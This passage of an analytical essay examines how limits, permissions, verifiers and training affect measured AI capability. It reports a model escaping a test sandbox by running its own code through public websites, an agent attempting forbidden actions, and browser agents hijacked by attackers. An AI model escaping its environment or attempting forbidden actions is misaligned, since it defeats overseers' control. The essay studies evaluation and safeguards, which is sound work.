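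Utah had already tried a similar sequence for renewals. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of that earlier pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the program then samples about 10% at random. For a renewal, a doctor has already made the diagnosis, but Nolla's system has to make its own, so a list of permitted drugs leaves more room for error than it does in the renewal pilot. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. Doctors qualify through years of education and tests of ability. The pilot's list and review stages mainly limit what the system is allowed to do, although the reviews also produce some evidence of its ability.

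The state has also made Nolla answerable for the results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the normal licensing rules for 12 months, only for the services in Nolla's proposal, and states that this is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. This liability gives the company a strong reason to find errors, but it doesn't give a reviewing physician any more information about the patient.

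### Oversight and accuracy in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats human oversight and accuracy as separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by interpreting and overriding its output and stopping the system. It also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 15 requires the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and the provider to declare that level in the instructions for use.

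A provider therefore can't make up for an inaccurate system just by having a person approve its outputs, and must make oversight possible even if the system is highly accurate. Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this authority is formal, and competence and training give the overseer a chance of making it real.

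Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

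## When a limit changes what the system can do

Suppose a shop uses a model to propose refunds and then, for privacy, stops letting it read order records. The model now has only the customer's message, which may not mention the price, so it proposes the right refund less often, even though its weights are the same and the shop has changed only what it may do. This is the hardest objection to answer when separating capability from authority. Permission to search, run code, keep notes or try out an action also supplies information, and a model with less information usually gives fewer right answers.

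The producible set is fixed only for a given input, not for a given request as the argument with sets at the start assumed. A tool's result becomes part of the input. The model might propose 40 dollars with probability 0.95 if it has the order record, and with probability 0.30 if it doesn't. A ban on reading orders therefore changes the probabilities the model computes, while the 100-dollar limit removes proposals after the model has computed them.

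### Tools and feedback as information

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that a tool can extend what the same model can do. They imagine a task whose answer includes m random bits that only the tool can supply. If the model solves the task with probability p when it has the tool, it solves it with probability p × 2⁻ᵐ when it has to guess the bits. For p = 0.9 and m = 20, the probability without the tool is less than one in a million. Similarly, a model can't deduce the price of an order from a message that doesn't mention it, however capable the model is.

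A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but a model that worked through every check in words would exceed its token limit. So a model may need a tool even when it knows exactly what to do.

Lin and Xu add that a system with a tool can do whatever the model could do alone, because it can leave the tool unused. But access to the tool can make some successes less likely, since the model may call it when reasoning would have worked better. In their experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model made 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. Only the version with a Python interpreter solved 15.4% of the problems in the set, and only the text-only version solved another 1.8%. But the tool-using version had also trained with the interpreter, so the two versions differed in their weights as well as their access to the tool.

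Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allows a cleaner comparison because it gives scores for the same models with and without tools. The table also includes DeepSeek's own figures for one of its models, as recorded by the benchmark tracker LLM Reference in *HLE With Tools*.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading specialised charts) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
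| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| BenchCAD (writing code for a part shown in pictures) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| BenchCAD | Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| BenchCAD | Claude Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% |

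The BenchCAD score measures how much the model's part overlaps with the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. On the two visual tests, the tools let a model crop an image and run code. On BenchCAD, it could also look at what its code had produced and correct it. These tools roughly doubled Fable 5.1's scores. On ArXivMath, the gain was five of 196 attempts, which could be chance.

A score without tools is also a poor guide to the score with them. Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored almost the same on BenchCAD without tools, but Opus 5 scored far higher with them. On Chartography, a 13-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 shrank to about three points with tools. How well a model uses tools depends on its weights, and a test without tools doesn't measure that skill.

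Even a failed action can supply information. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that code that doesn't run can still help a model reach the right answer, because the failure makes it revise its work. Code that runs but contains a logical mistake can do harm, because the model receives a wrong result with no sign that it is wrong. Running code made little difference on geometry problems.

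A limit can supply the same kind of feedback. When a permission checker refuses a request and returns the reason, the model can use that reason in its next attempt. In Yuan's experiment with checkable requests, a list of what the answer had missed helped far more than an instruction to try again. Giving reasons for refusals can therefore improve a system's results, even as the limit restricts what the system may do.

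*AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) treats permissions as one of eight settings of an agent, along with the model, context, tools, memory, and limits on resources and time. On 58 test tasks, a lean setup completed 6.9% and a full one 93.1%. A third setup, which started lean and added only what a failed task seemed to lack, completed 91.4%, with no tools on the typical task. When Babu took successful runs and cut back one setting at a time, the task still succeeded in half of 156 trials with fewer tools, but in none of 15 with less memory. These figures come from a simulated model with fixed behaviour, on tasks designed to need particular settings, so they don't indicate how much a real model would lose. They do illustrate why an organisation can't assume that withdrawing a permission will always reduce accuracy, or that it never will.

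### The model's ability and the system's ability

Someone who thinks governance and capability are separate can reply that the model's ability is different from the system's. Without the order records, the shop's system gets fewer refunds right, but the model is just as good at reading an order and working out what the shop owes. If the shop restores access, the system returns to its old accuracy at once, with no training.

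This reply is enough when the question is about the weights. A manager choosing between paying for a better model and restoring a permission needs to know whether the model or the missing permission is holding the system back. Someone who wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights should test the model with every useful tool, because the thief can attach tools too. In both cases, the system's current score would be misleading because it depends on the system's permissions and tools as well as the weights.

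The reply doesn't tell us how much a restriction worsens the results. A customer who receives the wrong refund isn't helped by the fact that the model could have worked out the right one. The score without tools is also no purer a measure of ability than the score with them, because every test involves some input, length limit and set of tools, even if that set is empty. The scores of 42.6% and 86.2% both describe Fable 5.1 under particular conditions. If "capability" meant the score without tools, then removing tools would leave capability unchanged by definition, and the shop would still not know how its privacy rule had affected refunds.

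The effect of withdrawing a permission depends on whether it lets the model take in information or act on the outside world. If the shop withdraws only the permission to pay refunds, the model's first proposal is the same as before, and a clerk can pay the refund. Withdrawing the permission to read orders makes the proposal worse, because the model has less information.

Many governance tools both limit what a model may do and change what it can do. When Anthropic tested a model on Humanity's Last Exam, it let the model open only web addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. Anthropic had found in internal testing that a model free to make up addresses could use public websites to run its own code outside the test environment. The restriction blocked that method, but it also kept the model from opening a useful page whose address it already knew.

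In a long task, limiting an agent's outputs can also limit its inputs. The agent's request to open a file is an output at one step, and the file's contents are an input at the next. If a gate blocks the request, the agent may never see a fact it needs for its final answer. This may explain some of agents' failures to complete ordinary work under permission systems.

### How a verifier's verdicts enter the weights

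Withdrawing a tool at least leaves the weights alone. Engineers can also use the verdicts of a verifier as training data, and then the effect of the limit passes into the model. The simplest method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning:

1. Engineers collect requests whose answers a program can check.
2. The model writes several answers to each request.
3. The verifier accepts or rejects each answer.
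4. The engineers discard the rejected answers and train the model on the rest. Training adjusts the weights so that each token of an accepted answer becomes more probable, given the text before it.
5. They may repeat the cycle with the new model.

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model answers request x with y, and let a(x) be the total probability of all the answers that the verifier accepts. If the new model imitated the accepted answers perfectly, its probabilities would be

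π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) / a(x) for accepted answers, and 0 for all others.

Perfect training against a verifier has the same effect as conditioning on permitted outputs, except that the effect remains after the verifier is removed. With the 100-dollar limit as the verifier, training on the harder refund request described earlier would raise the probability of the right 40-dollar refund to 0.43 and of the wrong 90-dollar refund to 0.57, because the verifier accepts both. The shop could then remove the limit, and the model would still not propose 400 dollars. If the verifier instead compared each proposal with the order, the model would learn to propose 40 dollars every time.

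Real training never imitates the accepted answers perfectly, but it also changes how the model handles requests that were not in the training data. A gate can't do this because it judges each proposal separately. For example, a model may learn to check the price before naming an amount, which helps with new orders. Bad habits spread in the same way. If the tests accept the refund program that always returns 40 dollars, training will reward the model for writing it.

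A company can do all this without planning to. If the shop trains its next model on its log of paid refunds, it trains on proposals that passed the limit.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, learns from rejected answers as well. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) define it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the verifier gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training tries to maximise the average reward. A widely used version called GRPO works as follows:

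1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. It caps the size of each change.
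5. The updated model writes new groups of answers, and the process repeats.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of groups.

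Developers use the method on a large scale. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a model that first learned from worked examples and was then trained with GRPO on nearly 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. After such training, the model answers differently even without the verifier. The check began as a limit, but it helped make a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Yue and colleagues more capable: the share of training problems that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%.

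### New ability or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether this gain reflects new abilities or only sharpening, in which training makes the model more likely to give right answers that the original model, called the base model, could already reach. To tell the two apart, they use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls.

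| | Chance of solving A in one attempt | Chance of solving B in one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with several families of models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the base model could also solve nearly everything that the trained model could. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, distillation, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, improved results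 at every number of attempts, presumably because the stronger model supplied something new.

One reply is that pass@k rewards luck, since a model given hundreds of attempts at a problem whose answer is a small number may reach it by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that measure RLVR helped at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the base model's successful solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of those problems, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Luck is an even less likely explanation for their programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. Guessing probably inflates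 the base models' scores in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Later experiments have given mixed results:

- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They regard this as sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly everything, but its reach grew slightly instead of shrinking.
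- *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model 19. All ten problems that had defeated the base model also defeated the trained one. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result.
- In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), ordinary GRPO training lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not.

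Strict sharpening would not produce the gains in the last of these experiments, but some of those gains may be due to chance. A problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in any given 256, so it can look like a loss or a gain even when the model's ability hasn't changed.

The best evidence for new ability comes from agents, which act over many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes agents trained with RL to find and use information. After three rounds, the trained model's single attempt scored as well as the base model's best of eight, and its best of two scored better than the base model's best of 16. *KARL* concludes that training expanded what the model could do. But sharpening would also give the trained model a large advantage at small numbers of attempts, and in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base models often needed tens or hundreds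 of attempts to catch up. *KARL*'s comparison stops at 16, so it can't rule out that the base model would catch up with more attempts.

Two studies also examined models' internal activity during training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. Bangera and Gupta trained small classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from a model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at all 13 training stages they examined. The studies measured different things, and neither shows whether a model can solve a problem it previously could not.

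Lin and Xu quote a theorem from earlier work that RLVR can never discover a correct solution if the base model gives it probability zero. This would favour sharpening, but the condition almost never holds, because a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability. The practical question is whether the base model can reach a solution in a feasible number of attempts.

By that standard, a higher success rate can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, which is practically never. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate at each step to 90%, it completes the long task about 12% of the time, although no single step is new to it.

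Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of RLVR depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, RLVR makes them more frequent. If it has every component skill but almost never combines them, RLVR may teach the combination, provided the model succeeds often enough during training to earn some reward. If it lacks a component skill, it needs other training first.

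Qu cites an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which a model had learned two functions, f and g, but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning (RL) taught it to compute f(g(x)) and to use what it had learned in new settings. In Qu's own tests on three small models, some versions could reliably carry out every component but did not improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution that the verifier could reward. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for RL to start improving them.

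This account fits the evidence better than either side's general claim. Most experiments that found sharpening used mathematics or programming problems that the base models could often solve given enough attempts, so training had little to add. The models were also small by current standards. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that longer training on more varied tasks might expand what a model can do, which its experiment did not test.

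If training only makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, an operator with a good verifier can get the same answers from the untrained model by sampling more and keeping those that pass. Training then saves computing time, and it helps most where no verifier is available during use. If training adds ability, the operator can't make up the difference by selecting from the untrained model's answers.

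### When the separation holds

A bound does not change a model's ability if it acts only on outputs and leaves the model's weights, inputs and tools unchanged. The model then gives every possible answer the same probability as it would without the bound, and the bound determines only which answers get through. The table applies this condition to the shop.

| Arrangement | Does the condition hold? | Reason |
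|---|---|---|
| A gate silently blocks refunds above 100 dollars | Yes | It acts after the model has finished |
| A clerk rejects a refund and handles the case alone | Yes | The model never learns of the decision |
| A gate returns the reason for a refusal and allows another attempt | For the first attempt only | The reason is a new input |
| The model may not read order records | No | The model loses an input |
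| A gate blocks a search in the middle of a task | No | The result would have been an input to later steps |
| The shop trains the model on refunds that passed the limit | No | The weights change |

A token mask is a borderline case. It doesn't change the weights or the request, but the tokens it forces become inputs to later steps, as in the equation that a model got wrong after a forced opening. The condition therefore holds at each step, but not always for the whole answer.

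A limit can also easily stop meeting this condition over time. The shop's 100-dollar limit meets the condition when first installed, but no longer does once an engineer adds a helpful error message, lets the model keep notes on which refunds went through, or uses the payment log to train the next version.

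## How to tell a tighter limit from a more capable model

If the shop's refund system makes fewer wrong payments after an update, the drop alone doesn't show whether the supplier improved the model, tightened the limit or did both. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) states that evaluators can attribute a change in performance to the model only if they hold the surrounding software fixed. According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), researchers routinely report gains from agent software but rarely measure how much of the gain comes from the model.

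### Four runs on the same questions

An evaluator can separate the causes by testing the old and new models, each with and without the bound:

1. Choose questions that the people who wrote the bound have not used, and fix the scoring rule in advance.
2. Run all four combinations with the same prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts.
3. Record what the model wrote before the bound acted as well as what the system delivered, and grade both.
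4. Sort every case by whether the answer was right or wrong, and whether the system delivered or withheld it.
5. Compare the runs question by question, and repeat them to see how much the results vary by chance.

If the limit acts only on finished answers, the evaluator can run each model once and apply the limit to the stored answers. A limit that returns error messages or blocks a step in the middle of a task requires a separate run, because it changes the model's later input.

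A confidence score of 0.8 might mean a 10% chance of error for one model and a 30% chance for another, so applying the same threshold to both may not limit them equally. The evaluator can instead choose thresholds that give both models the same coverage or the same estimated chance of error.

In the earlier example, a model got 700 of 1,000 questions right and a threshold let through 600 of its answers. Suppose a new model gets 800 right and its own threshold lets through 700 answers, of which 665 are right.

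| System | Right, delivered | Right, withheld | Wrong, delivered | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no threshold | 700 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Old model, threshold | 540 | 160 | 60 | 240 |
| New model, no threshold | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| New model, threshold | 665 | 135 | 35 | 165 |

The two columns of right answers add up to 700 for the old model and 800 for the new one, with or without a threshold. The total therefore reflects the model's ability to answer, and the threshold determines how many of the right answers reach users.

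A customer usually can't switch the limit off but can compare the old and new systems' answers to the same questions. A stricter threshold can withhold a wrong answer but can't correct it. If many questions that used to get wrong answers now get right ones, something else has changed, such as the model, the number of attempts or the information available. Some answers also change by chance, so the customer should first ask the old system the same questions twice to see how many do.

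In safety tests, the evaluator should also record which component stopped each output. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested the same model behind two different guards, which are separate programs that block harmful requests. One system refused all 100 requests and the other refused 91, so they looked about equally safe. In the first system, the guard produced 99 of the refusals. In the second, the guard could not read the requests, and the model made all 91 refusals by itself.

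### What each headline figure hides

A buyer might have to choose between the old model with a threshold and the new model without one. Each of the usual figures leaves out something the buyer needs to know.

| Headline figure | Old model, threshold | New model, no threshold | What the figure hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of delivered answers | 90% | 80% | The 400 questions that got no answer |
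| Right answers delivered, as a share of all questions | 54% | 80% | Whether the other questions got a wrong answer or none |
| Wrong answers delivered, as a share of all questions | 6% | 20% | That a system could score 0% by delivering nothing |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% | How many of the answers are right |
| Share of the model's errors withheld | 80% | 0% | The 160 right answers withheld with them |

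*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, despite its many more wrong answers. Because the models themselves declined, there were no withheld answers to grade, so the figures don't show how many of the declined questions gpt-5-thinking-mini could have answered correctly.

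The number of violations an agent completes doesn't show how many it attempted. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden action in 82% of cases, but the surrounding checks stopped half of those attempts, so only 41% of cases ended in a violation. Without those checks, the violation rate could double with no change in the model.

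### What a wrong answer costs

To choose between the two systems, the buyer has to estimate the cost of errors and missing answers. Suppose a delivered error costs 10 units and a withheld answer costs 1, because the question has to be passed to a person. The old model with its threshold then costs 60 × 10 + 400 × 1 = 1,000 units, and the new model without one costs 200 × 10 = 2,000. The old system is cheaper, although it delivers 260 fewer right answers.

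If a delivered error costs c units instead, the two systems cost the same when

60c + 400 = 200c,

which gives c = 400/140, or about 2.9. Below that price, the new model without a threshold is cheaper. At a price of 2, for example, it costs 400 units and the old system 520. The price of a withheld answer matters too. If errors still cost 10 but each withheld answer costs more than 3.5, perhaps because no qualified person is available, the new model is again cheaper.

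The new model is still the better one. At the original prices, it costs 2,000 units against the old model's 3,000 when neither has a threshold, and 650 against 1,000 when both do. The buyer's first comparison favoured the old model only because the old model had a threshold and the new one didn't. The best choice here is the new model with a threshold, but a buyer who tested only the two systems on offer would have missed it.

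### Reading the four results

A threshold can't increase the number of correct answers delivered, but some other limits can. The next table gives invented scores, in tasks completed out of 100, for four possible patterns.

| Old model, no bound | Old model, bound | New model, no bound | New model, bound | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 | The new model is better, and the bound makes no difference |
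| 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 | The models are equally good, and the gain comes from the bound |
| 60 | 70 | 75 | 75 | The bound prevents errors that only the old model makes |
| 60 | 70 | 75 | 65 | The bound prevents the old model's errors but gets in the new model's way |

In the third row, a company that already had the bound would see its score rise by only 5 points when it changed models, although the models differ by 15 points without the bound. A company that installed the new model and the bound together would see its score rise by 15 points and might credit the bound with some of the gain. Similarly, in one of the format experiments described earlier, a mask clearly helped a small model but hardly changed the accuracy of a much larger one from the same family. A bound with no measurable benefit may still be worth keeping, because 100 tasks are too few to reveal rare but serious errors.

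When a bound's effect depends on the model, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports tests in which attackers tried to take over a model as it used a web browser. Without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards, 0.5% succeeded against Opus 4.8. If we change the model first and then add the safeguards, the model accounts for 19 points of the improvement and the safeguards for 31. But if the same safeguards would have cut the rate for Sonnet 4.6 to 1%, adding them first would make them account for almost the entire improvement. An evaluator should therefore report the results for each model with and without safeguards, rather than a single share for the bound.

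The safeguarded figure also depends on how hard the attackers tried to beat the safeguards. Anthropic's results appear in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that some of the card's safeguarded scores measure how a filter handles normal use rather than a determined attempt to break it.

Published comparisons often lack one of the four runs. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program for each of several text games to reject illegal moves and make the model try again. Illegal moves had accounted for 78% of Flash's losses in a chess competition. On 16 one-player games, Flash earned an average reward of 0.673 alone and 0.745 with the programs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 0.707 alone. This shows that a small model with a good move-checking program can beat a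 larger one without it. The researchers did not run Pro with the programs, so the results don't show whether they make up for a weakness that Pro lacks or would help Pro just as much.

Flash also wrote programs that played these games without using a model. The programs scored 0.870, higher than any of the models tested, including GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting (0.844). A run without the model is a useful addition to the other four because it shows how much of a score the surrounding code could achieve by itself.

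### Two evaluations that separate the causes

*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office tasks, with and without guardrails that check each tool call before it runs. The guardrails can let the call pass, return a correction and allow up to two retries, or block the call and alert a person. The gains from adding them ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two best models, gained almost six points, so stronger models did not always gain less.

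Naik and colleagues also counted the tasks whose result changed for Opus 4.5. With the guardrails, the model succeeded at 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without them, and failed two of the 429 it had completed. These counts are more informative than the net gain of 28 because running an unchanged system twice should produce about as many new failures as new successes. With only two new failures, chance probably explains few of the 30 new successes.

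The improvement is therefore probably real, but blocking alone did not cause it. The guardrails run on a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reads the conversation and sends the agent instructions on what to fix, so the guardrails give the agent information as well as restricting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the tasks and judged the results. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

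*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used results that companies and researchers had already submitted to public leaderboards to estimate the separate effects of models and their scaffolds. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools, prompts and retries. It may also limit what the model can do, but much of it exists to help the model. In 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, differences between models appeared to explain 53% of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds 38%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold the rest. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so the data gave little basis for separating a model's effect from its scaffold's.

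Bulut then kept only the 35 runs where each model had been tested in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. The model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%, though with so few runs, the model's true share could plausibly be from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where far more of the combinations had been tried, the model's share was 88% and the scaffold's was 8%.

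These shares don't predict what a single upgrade will do. The SWE-bench runs span almost three years, so they include very weak and very strong models, which makes the model's share large. Teams also chose their own combinations of model and scaffold, so the shares don't measure causal effects. Some combinations were far from the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

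### Other changes that can look like the effect of a limit

As with format constraints, an evaluator can mistake the effect of a changed prompt for the effect of a bound. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested a written governance procedure of about 5,200 characters, placed before each task in a healthcare benchmark. On requests for insurers' approval of treatment, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 10 of 25 tasks with the procedure and 6 without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 either way. The procedure gave the models instructions but didn't remove any outputs from those they could produce, so the gain isn't evidence about bounds. With 25 tasks, a difference of four could also easily be due to chance. The effect of such instructions also varies between models. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that constraints written into a prompt helped GPT-4o but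 harmed GPT-5. To isolate the effect of a bound, the evaluator should use the same instructions in the runs with and without it.

The method used to extract and score answers can affect a model's measured results more than the limit does. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same safety questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, but another model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Gringras also found that using a simple keyword rule to spot refusals would have changed four of five findings, reversing some of them.

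Scaffolds can also change the question without the evaluator noticing. One scaffold that Gringras tested split each question into parts, sent them to the model in separate calls, and left the answer options out of most of those calls. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6's safety score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, so the average of the two barely changed.

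Extra attempts can raise a model's score whether or not it runs under a bound. When Johnson and Naimi replaced the general procedure with a checklist for each task, Opus 4.8 passed 68% of the insurance tasks with a single attempt and 84% when the system chose among five attempts. So if a bound allows two retries, the run without the bound should also get three attempts, with a rule for choosing among them that doesn't use the bound.

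A system that withholds answers tends to answer the easier questions. The old model's 90% accuracy covers only the 600 questions on which it was most confident, while the new model's 80% covers all 1,000. Suppose the new model gets 570 of those 600 right and 230 of the other 400. On the 600 questions that both models answered, the new model is 95% accurate and the old model 90%, although the new model's reported accuracy is ten points lower.

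Finally, people may write the rules after seeing the test. Naik and colleagues designed their guardrails around failures they had observed, then measured them on the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. Worked examples in a prompt can leak answers more directly. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that the examples supplied with one of the standard agents for τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, overlap with the benchmark's test set. The paper's own experiment used a different part of the benchmark, where changing only the agent's scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points. Writing the rules and examples on one set of tasks and testing on another avoids this problem.

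### Safety scores that follow capability

An evaluator can also mistake a more capable model for a safer one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They combined models' scores on knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score, then correlated each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

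Two benchmarks of how well chat models satisfy human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with general capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress in safety "safetywashing". The result is less surprising for these two benchmarks than it would be for a test of resistance to misuse, because people naturally prefer answers from better models. More capability can even make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help with a weapon design that GPT-2 could not produce.

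*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a later paper by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), shows that the result can depend on which score researchers take from a benchmark. It studied R-Judge, in which a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16.

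Indiscriminate caution can also raise the headline score, F1. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe finds all the unsafe ones and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models tested scored. Its specificity is zero because it never labels a safe record correctly. A guard that blocked every action could get the same F1 while making an agent useless.

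Correlations from only a few models can also mislead. Across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85, which would have suggested that specificity, too, mostly measured capability. The correlation fell to 0.16 once they had tested 20 models.
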